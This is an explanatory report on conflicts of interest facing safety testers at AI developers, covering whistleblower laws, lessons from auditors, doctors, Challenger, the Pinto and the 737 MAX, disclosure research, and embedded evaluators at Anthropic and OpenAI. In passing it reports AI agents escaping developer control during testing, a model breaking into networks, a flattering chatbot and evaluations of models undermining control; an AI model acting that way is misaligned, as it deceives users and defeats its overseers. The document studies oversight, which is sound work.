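California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the leading developers from retaliation if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. That should cover the tester but perhaps not an engineer in another department who sees the same problem. Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone at the company with the power to investigate.

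The tester doesn't need to show that anyone has broken the law, but the danger she reports has to be extreme. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that can break into well-defended networks might meet it. Hitzig's worry about advertising almost certainly wouldn't, nor would the doubts of the testers who thought the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off.

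SB 53 also protects people who report violations of the act itself, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the tester's company ignored its own framework, she could report that without showing that a catastrophe was likely. But a company can narrow this protection by promising less in its framework.

SB 53 doesn't list journalists or outside researchers among the people staff may report to. It might not have protected the three dismissed researchers even if they had warned Greenblatt about a catastrophic danger.

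In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report to the authorities and, in some cases, people who go public, for example when a breach may pose an imminent danger to the public. A worry about risk isn't enough unless it points to a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who thinks her company has neglected one may have grounds to report a breach. Staff outside the EU, such as those in San Francisco, would have more trouble relying on these rules than staff in Paris.

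No US federal statute specifically protects AI workers who report a danger that breaks no law. Since Anthropic's stock market listing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect its staff if they report that the company has misled shareholders, which could include misleading them about safety. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. An employee would only have to reasonably believe that the danger existed. The bill would also stop companies from using advance agreements to force such disputes into private arbitration.

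| Law or bill | Status | Does it cover a danger if nobody has broken a law? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic and the employee works on safety risks |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force | Yes, for a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | In force | No, but neglecting a serious risk may itself be a breach |
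| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in early November 2026 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

Sayidali and colleagues wrote to persuade Congress to pass such protections, but they have a fair point about the threshold. Employees who notice a danger early seldom know how many people it could kill, and one who waits until she can argue that it could kill 50 may speak too late to prevent the deaths.

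Even a strong law would leave a whistleblower with practical difficulties. A company rarely admits to retaliation and can usually cite another reason, such as a broken rule about messaging apps. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that the federal bill would give people six years to bring a claim. That is generous, but a tester on a work visa may have to leave the country long before a court decides whether her dismissal was legal.

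The bill's prospects are uncertain. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the protections that already exist. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its authors planned to replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Depending on the final text, this could have removed SB 53's protection for employees. One of the bill's authors is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Members will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress begins in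 January 2027.

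## How far do auditors, doctors and engineers resemble AI developers' staff?

Auditors, doctors and engineers have long made judgments that protect other people while being paid by someone with an interest in the result. Researchers know far more about them than about AI developers' staff because courts, regulators and crash investigators have forced the release of many of their records. The tester's position resembles theirs in some ways, but she usually has more money at stake and fewer outsiders checking her work.

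### Auditors and the client who pays

American law requires publicly traded companies to have outside auditors check their accounts. Each company hires and pays its own auditor, but the Supreme Court said in 1984 that the auditor owes "ultimate allegiance" to creditors, shareholders and the investing public.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes the pressures on auditors to favour their clients. Managers can drop an auditor who annoys them, and are more likely to do so after a critical report. Auditors at every level take jobs with companies they have audited. The big audit firms also sold consulting and other services, which by 1999 brought in 70% of their profits. A large firm could survive losing one client, but the loss might end the career of the partner in charge of that account.

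The paper mainly argues that few auditors are corrupt and that most slant their conclusions without knowing it. Suppose an auditor approves an accounting practice that is barely within the rules. A year later the client goes slightly beyond them, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. The year after that, he approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and the client are both covering up. Moore and colleagues call this gradual process "moral seduction".

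They suggest that something like it happened at Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Enron collapsed in 2001 after cutting its reported profits by $650 million. But some people at Andersen had seen the problem. The firm had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to the rules, and its leaders overruled the group's advice on Enron. Staff also shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. (A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because of the judge's instructions to the jury, but by then Andersen had all but ceased to exist.)

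The shredding is consistent with the four-year story, which ends in a cover-up. But Moore and colleagues offer that story as a hypothesis, and Andersen's conduct would look much the same from outside if its partners had knowingly given in from the start.

It is hard to see what evidence would settle whether consulting fees bias auditors. At hearings in 2000, members of the Securities and Exchange Commission looked for an email or memo proving that the fees had tainted an audit, and the industry's lobbyists replied that there wasn't one. Moore and colleagues answer that an auditor with an unconscious bias would never write such a memo. That is true, but an unbiased auditor wouldn't write one either, so the lack of a memo doesn't show whether auditors were biased.

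Some auditors broke rules that they could hardly have misread. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the commission that partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers had regularly held investments in companies the firm audited. The rules plainly forbade this, yet few of the partners sold in time, even though they knew that regulators were about to check. Perhaps they didn't think that a few shares could matter.

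Researchers also disagree about whether consulting fees made audits worse. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

An auditor most resembles a tester at an AI developer in that both answer to someone who wants a particular result. One concerning difference is that the tester's company gives her equity as part of her pay, whereas an auditor who held the same stake in a client would be breaking the profession's rules.

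### Doctors and drug companies

*Of principles and pens* (Steinman et al., 2001) surveyed 117 trainee doctors at one American university about gifts and other promotion from drug companies. Of the 105 who replied, 61% said promotion didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed other doctors were equally unaffected.

Both answers could be correct, so they don't prove self-deception. If promotion influenced only the other 39%, the 61% would be right about themselves and right that it influenced other doctors. To show that anyone was mistaken, the researchers would have had to compare each doctor's answer with her prescriptions. The survey does show that some trainees ignored their own standards. Thirteen thought it wrong to accept lunches at conferences and 18 thought it wrong to accept pens, but all of them had accepted the gifts they objected to.

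There is much more evidence on research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared studies funded by the maker of a drug or device with studies that had other funding.

| Finding | How often in company-sponsored studies, relative to others (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
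|---|---|---|
| The product worked | 1.27 times (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| The overall conclusion favored the product | 1.34 times (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| The results on harms favored the product | 1.37 times (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| The conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 times (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence for this difference as moderate quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality. The figure for harms is too uncertain to use.

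Ordinary quality checks didn't reveal the problem. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments as carefully as the others and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The bottom row of the table suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers write up the results, as it did when the tester's six pages were reduced to "some test instability".

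At least part of the gap has an innocent explanation. A company would be foolish to pay for trials of drugs it expected to fail, so its trials should succeed more often. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by comparing trials in which different sponsors had tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. Publication bias, the tendency for disappointing trials to go unpublished, was an important part of the reason.

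The industry-funded trials that doctors hear most about usually favor the sponsor. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, this was true of 92% of trials funded by industry alone and about 80% of those with mixed funding. But trials with favorable results probably attract more citations, so these figures would be high even without any bias.

AI developers also test their own products and choose what to publish. But nobody could yet repeat Oostrom's comparison for AI models, because outsiders seldom get to test the same model, in the same form, before its release. If external evaluators did so for a few dozen models and regularly found more danger than the developers had, that would be the best available evidence of bias in the developers' tests. Like the drug studies, it wouldn't show whether the staff believed their own results.

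### *Challenger*

The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched on 28 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During the break, one of them told another to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and they then recommended a launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing its crew of seven. The cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the boosters, and hot gas had escaped through it.

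Diane Vaughan thought that this meeting mattered less than the years before it. She traced the history of the joint back to 1981, when engineers first found that gas had damaged an O-ring. They investigated, worked out a cause, calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. They did much the same after later flights, and gradually came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. By the time of the meeting, they strongly suspected that cold weather made the joint less safe, but they had little of the numerical data that NASA expected.

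According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, managers had compared the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and had seen no pattern. They left out the undamaged flights, although those data were also available. Across all the flights, damage had occurred on all four at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The tester made a similar mistake when she examined only the runs in which the model broke in.

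Vaughan's critics think she was too easy on the managers. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that she had used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the joint could cause a catastrophe. He told the commission that NASA seemed determined to launch, and that the engineers had to prove launching was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch.

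Her account explains the earlier years, when the engineers themselves kept approving the joint, more convincingly than the last evening, when the people who knew the joint best said no and their managers overruled them. Both failures could happen at the same AI developer. A team might in good faith accept a little more odd behavior from each new model, and executives might then overrule the team when one finally worried it.

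### The Ford Pinto

Dennis Gioia worked at Ford and could describe his own thoughts about the Pinto's fuel tank, whereas Bazerman and Tenbrunsel had to guess what people there were thinking. In *Pinto fires and personal ethics*, Gioia (1992) recounts that he joined the company in 1972 as a long-haired opponent of the Vietnam War who distrusted big business. He told his friends he could do more to change it from the inside.

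A year later he was coordinating Ford's recalls, with about 100 under way and new faults reported all the time. A colleague said they had time only to "put out the big fires and spit on the little ones". At first he woke at night wondering whether he had left somebody in danger, but he soon learned to keep his feelings out of it, since he couldn't recall every car that might have a fault.

Gioia looked for faults that happened often or had a cause he could trace. Reports of Pintos burning after slow rear-end collisions met neither test. Photographs of one car in which several people had died disturbed him, but he filed them with the rest. Then he saw a burned-out Pinto at a company depot and was so revolted that he put the case up for review. His colleagues wondered why he had bothered, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall.

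The office later learned that fuel tanks had ruptured in eight of Ford's 11 crash tests. Staff compared the Pinto with rival small cars and found it the worst, but not by much. They again voted against a recall, and so did he. Ford recalled the cars in 1978, three years after he left.

Gioia explains his conduct by "scripts", the mental routines that let people handle familiar situations without thinking each one through. His routine for sorting faults did not include ethical questions, so he did not ask any. He remembers "no strong *ethical* overtones to the case whatsoever".

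He was writing nearly two decades later, but he also mentions that he owned a Pinto throughout this period and then sold it to his sister, which is strong evidence that he didn't see the danger.

Scripts explain the first vote better than the second. By the second vote, he and his colleagues had the crash test results. They noticed the danger but decided it didn't justify a recall, because competitors' cars were nearly as bad. OpenAI's clause about rivals invites the same comparison, although its conditions are meant to limit its effect.

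The most notorious document in the Pinto case is evidence of how Ford argued against a regulation, but much weaker evidence of why its engineers left the car's fuel tank where it was. It compared the $137 million cost of safer fuel systems with $49.5 million for the deaths, burns and lost cars they would prevent, valuing each death at $200,000. Gioia treats it as Ford's justification for not changing the tank. But the legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that Ford had written it for the regulator, about fuel leaks when cars roll over, and that it covered vehicles from every manufacturer.

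### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's engineers most resemble testers at AI developers, because some of them judge their employer's aircraft on behalf of the public. The Federal Aviation Administration authorizes about 1,400 Boeing employees to make safety decisions in its name while Boeing pays them. Aviacionaldia (2021) reports that such employees approved the final design of MCAS, software that could automatically push the 737 MAX's nose down, after a redesign had made the software significantly more dangerous. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

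Boeing had a financial interest in how much training the 737 MAX required. In 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots couldn't switch freely between the MAX and the older 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Managers wanted pilots to need no simulator training, and engineers left out some safety features that might have required it. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing didn't tell the FAA.

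Somebody at Boeing therefore knew about the danger years before the crashes, but the company as a whole seems to have assumed that airline pilots would react faster than its own test pilot had. The House Transportation Committee documents the incentive and the ignored test but can't tell whether the people who relied on that assumption believed it.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, before either crash, 39% of the responding employees who certified aircraft said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. After the crashes, the FAA found that 35% of the employees it spoke to raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. But the FAA spoke to only 32 people, so the 35% represents 11 of them. Even if it chose them at random, the true share could be between about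 20% and 52%.

The problem persisted after it drew attention. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, a later survey commissioned by Boeing found that nearly a quarter of these employees still feared retaliation for raising safety issues, although concerns seemed to be declining. Boeing (2020) said it had worked hard to strengthen its safety culture. Yet Gulf News' *May survey results were released in a memo ahead of a hearing* reported that in May 2024, four months after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, fewer than half of Boeing's frontline factory staff said schedule pressure hadn't lowered their team's standards.

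These employees must have noticed the pressure, since they reported it. A Senate Commerce Committee report describes an aviation engineer named Kucera who also recognized his conflict. He had to test General Electric's engines for the FAA while preparing them to pass, which he said "would cross a line that should not be crossed". An AI researcher who trains a model and then tests whether it is dangerous is in much the same position, except that no regulator has made a rule against her doing both.

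The FAA was a weaker check on Boeing than it should have been. Its managers overruled the agency's technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Still, the FAA had experts who objected, and Congress could read the record of their objections.

### The four groups side by side

| | Auditors | Doctors | Engineers at Thiokol, Ford and Boeing | AI developers' staff |
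|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to third parties | Yes, to investors and creditors | Mainly to patients | Professional codes put public safety first, and some Boeing staff also act for the FAA | No professional duty, only company promises and a few new laws |
| Licence | Required to sign an audit | Required | Seldom required for such jobs, though the FAA must authorize Boeing's certifiers | None |
| Personal liability | Investors can sue, and regulators can ban an auditor | Patients can sue, and boards can withdraw a licence | Mostly falls on the employer | Almost untested |
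| Size of stake | Fees and a career that may depend on one client | From a free pen to a large speaking fee | Salary, promotion and a job | The same, plus equity that is often worth millions |
| Speed and clarity of feedback | Slow, but a bankruptcy exposes bad accounts | Quick for an obvious mistake, slow for a slight bias in prescribing | Sometimes slow, but hard to miss after a crash | Quick for a flattering chatbot, and absent so far for the worst dangers |
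| Agreed standards | Detailed accounting rules | Clinical guidelines and rules for trials | Detailed for aircraft, looser for 1970s cars | Each company writes most of its own |
| Do they openly name the danger? | Rarely | More readily in colleagues than in themselves | Often inside the company, seldom outside it | Yes, even to reporters |

The table makes the older professions look slightly better than they are. Licensing and professional rules didn't prevent the misconduct at Andersen, and the law rarely punishes individual engineers. In 2022, a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, the only Boeing employee to stand trial over the MAX.

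### Can people who warn of catastrophe be blind to it?

AI developers' staff say that their industry might kill everyone, and more than 1,300 of them have signed a letter asking for it to slow down. Andersen's partners, by contrast, didn't tell newspapers that their audits might wreck the economy. These AI staff know that the product could be dangerous, so blindness in that sense doesn't explain their conduct. Fear of dismissal and their own stated reasons for staying explain it better.

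But Gioia also knew that lives depended on his work, and lost sleep over it. He still missed one thin file among hundreds. Likewise, a tester could believe that AI has a one in ten chance of ending the world and still see nothing important in five crashed runs. Her belief might even make such problems easier to miss, if she compares each one with extinction and finds most of them small, though no study has tested this.

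Staff can also be more frank about the technology than about themselves. When AI researchers warn the public, they usually talk about models, deadlines and executives, and seldom say that their own shares in the company may have made them too lenient about a test result.

Researchers could quickly put the trainee doctors' two questions to AI developers' staff, asking whether equity influences how they judge a model's safety and whether it influences their colleagues' judgment. As with the doctors, the answers alone wouldn't show who was wrong. But if nearly everyone suspected their colleagues of bias and hardly anyone suspected themselves, staff's openness about the risk of catastrophe would be poor protection against that bias.

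Openness gives AI developers one advantage. Boisjoly's memo stayed inside Thiokol until after the accident, whereas outsiders already know that many AI researchers are worried and can ask what they are worried about. It would help most if the researchers could be specific, because a regulator can investigate a list of skipped tests much more easily than an estimate of the chance of extinction.

### What corrects the other professions?

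Professional bodies, accident investigations and settled standards mostly work after someone has done something wrong, by exposing the error and sometimes stopping others from repeating it. They also help people who want to refuse to sign off on something. An auditor can tell a client that accounting rules forbid what it wants and that signing could end his career. A tester at an AI developer can point only to her company's safety framework, which the people pressing her to sign may be free to rewrite.

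Aviation probably has the best accident records of any industry, but people in it still resisted the lesson of the first MAX crash. Boeing and the FAA both tended to blame the pilots. In February 2019 a senior FAA official told members of Congress that the crash was a "one off". A second MAX crashed the following month, and regulators grounded the plane only after that. It stayed grounded for 20 months, and investigations eventually traced the problem to decisions made years earlier.

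AI has the beginnings of such a record. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack resembled an accident inquiry, but it needed OpenAI's consent. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. Nobody has published comparable figures for its rivals, so we can't tell whether OpenAI is more careless than they are or better at noticing these incidents.

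Learning from accidents also requires the early ones to be small enough to survive. A recall office that waits for a pattern of failures will eventually catch a bad fuel tank, but only after people have been hurt or killed. This approach makes no sense for a danger whose first occurrence could kill millions. AI developers therefore need standards that work before the first accident, which the other professions have found hardest to achieve.

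### The lawsuits

AI developers now face some of the legal pressure that auditors and doctors have long faced. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate protection. It wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

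California also has an interest in the industry's success. According to the Los Angeles Times, venture capital for AI, half of it connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued, which compares well with the FAA's deference to Boeing.

The fines alone may not worry anyone. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, they would owe $400,000 in total, about a year's salary for one senior engineer. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every user who read a misleading statement. A court order restricting how OpenAI trains its models could matter more than a fine of either size.

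So far, staff face little personal legal risk. California's complaint allows for 100 unnamed defendants, but this is a common legal precaution and doesn't mean the state plans to pursue employees. Florida has gone further by suing Sam Altman along with his company. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. That claim is also unproven, but it is relevant to any executive who has to decide how to respond to a tester's doubts.

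Moore and colleagues doubted that the threat of lawsuits did much to restrain auditors, because a distant and uncertain penalty influences them less than a client who is unhappy today. The same is probably true of a tester at an AI developer nine days before a launch. Any lawsuit would most likely be against her company and would affect her through its share price.

Lawsuits can also make it harder to discuss danger inside a company. While Gioia worked at Ford, its legal office made staff write "condition" instead of "problem" or "failure", even in service bulletins, because those words might sound like an admission of guilt. Lawyers at an AI developer might give similar advice for good legal reasons. The tester would then describe her five crashed runs as a "test condition", and an executive reading her report would have even less reason to ask about them.

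## Which remedies reduce the bias, and which only appear to?

The easiest remedy for the tester's conflict would be a line at the top of her report stating how many of the company's shares she owns. Lawmakers and professional bodies rely heavily on such disclosure. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found it in virtually every policy meant to limit the effects of conflicts of interest. Readers who know about the shares can allow for possible bias, and the tester may take more care if she expects them to.

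### Disclosure

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Students acting as estimators saw each jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and earned more the more accurately they guessed its value. Students acting as advisers could examine the jar for longer, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimator a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators advised by the second group knew how their adviser was paid.

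| What raised the adviser's pay | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, which the estimator didn't know | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, which the estimator knew | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The estimators did trust the advice less, but they marked it down by only about $2.70 more than the estimators who knew nothing, so their guesses still went up. (The $18.14 is close to the jars' true average, but only by luck. Individual guesses missed by more, and the estimators earned less.)

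Advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel that a fair warning entitles them to push harder. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examined both explanations and found that a partial remedy was to let people compare biased advice directly with unbiased advice, which helped them discount the biased advice better. The tester's company could do this by getting a second report from someone without shares, which would be useful even if the tester disclosed nothing.

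Disclosure can also put pressure on the reader. In experiments that Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain published in 2013, people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. A manager who has read about the tester's shares might find it awkward to ask for the test to be run again.

Disclosure has helped in some laboratory experiments, particularly when advisers faced penalties or their clients learned how good the advice was. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. They think it is much less reliable in medicine, where bias is often unintentional. If they are right, disclosure is least useful against a blind spot, because a tester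 who doesn't notice her bias can't tell anyone how large it is.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They also concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion doesn't carry over easily to AI, because the advisers' clients wanted good advice, whereas an AI developer choosing among evaluators may prefer a lenient one. Competition could therefore make evaluators more lenient.

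Disclosure at Anthropic would also tell readers very little. If 96% of staff hold more than $1 million in equity, as Hill estimates, executives can already assume that the tester does, and the executives hold shares themselves. Disclosing amounts would be more informative, but nobody knows how much to discount the results of a cyber test when the tester holds $5 million in shares.

Disclosure may do more good when people can still avoid a conflict. In a 2014 paper, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict tended to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. An AI developer could apply this by letting safety staff choose between shares and cash, and publishing how many chose each.

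### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The evidence is stronger for changing who picks and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, of a different system at 233 factories chosen at random from 473.

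Each of the 233 factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then went back to some factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but 59% did, and many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, with the worst polluters making most of the cuts.

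Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The trial has two weaknesses as a guide to AI. It introduced several changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Also, auditors who reported a reading just under the pollution limit at a heavily polluting factory must often have known it was false. The trial is therefore better evidence about dishonest reports than about sincere but biased ones, though an auditor who can't win repeat business by pleasing the factory also has less reason to fool himself.

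The regulator's backing gave the reforms force. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team from the start. A factory that ignored a bad audit risked punishment, while an AI developer that gets a bad report from an evaluator may risk only embarrassment.

Much of the system could still work for AI. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund could assign each new model to one of several qualified evaluators by lottery. A second team could repeat a random tenth of the tests. There are far fewer qualified evaluators than pollution auditors, and each new team would need time to learn a developer's systems, so the fund might assign a team to a developer for two years instead of to a single model. The fund would also have to check evaluators for links to the developer's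 rivals, because evaluators would see valuable secrets.

No leading AI developer does this yet, but Anthropic has endorsed part of the idea.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators, who would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full, including its comparison of these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same.

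Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither existed yet. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, which would probably be enough to start a pooled fund.

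Accenture is also Anthropic's largest customer for the programming tool Claude Code, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture would therefore have to explain a damning report to clients it had helped to adopt Claude. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organizations, published an open letter on this problem. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet, and to accept no reward that depends on what they find.

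As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks had softened.

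A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work inside the company. OpenAI then signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The clearest way to compare what the two companies have done is to compare METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
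| Team | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Four agreed claims about whether models try to undermine control of them |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
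| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publishing | No veto, but the company can require narrow redactions | No veto on conclusions, but the company can redact confidential evidence |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's terms. METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

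Apollo has to be more careful with what it hears from staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes its right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

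Suppose the tester wants to tell someone about her five crashed runs. At Anthropic, she could probably mention them to a METR evaluator down the corridor, who might also find them in the test records. At OpenAI, an evaluator from Apollo could look into them only if they were relevant to one of its four claims. If she weren't on the approved list and approached Apollo herself, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI before they could discuss anything of substance (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), so she would probably keep quiet if she were afraid of her manager.

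OpenAI's evaluators also can't read its internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that outside researchers need to talk to employees because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

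Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI has made a more limited start. Mowshowitz approves of OpenAI's choice of partners but says their access falls short of what Altman promised. In early December, Nightingale researchers warned that the limits on access could stop Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That would be disappointing, but Apollo could at least tell the public why.

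### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict. But METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

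Non-profit evaluators may have conflicts of interest too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces many of them to a small network of donors and organizations concerned with the catastrophic risks of AI, and some of the evaluators' staff used to work for the developers. These ties could bias an evaluator in either direction. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic may go easy on it, while a donor who fears human extinction may welcome an alarming report. The paper documents the ties but doesn't show that they have changed any finding.

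His criticisms of the AI Evaluator Forum's detailed conflict rules are easier to act on. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he points out that the rules don't cover an evaluator's recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. He also thinks they can't address evaluators' hopes of being invited back. METR needs access to Anthropic's models to do its work, so even without a fee it has something to lose by annoying the company.

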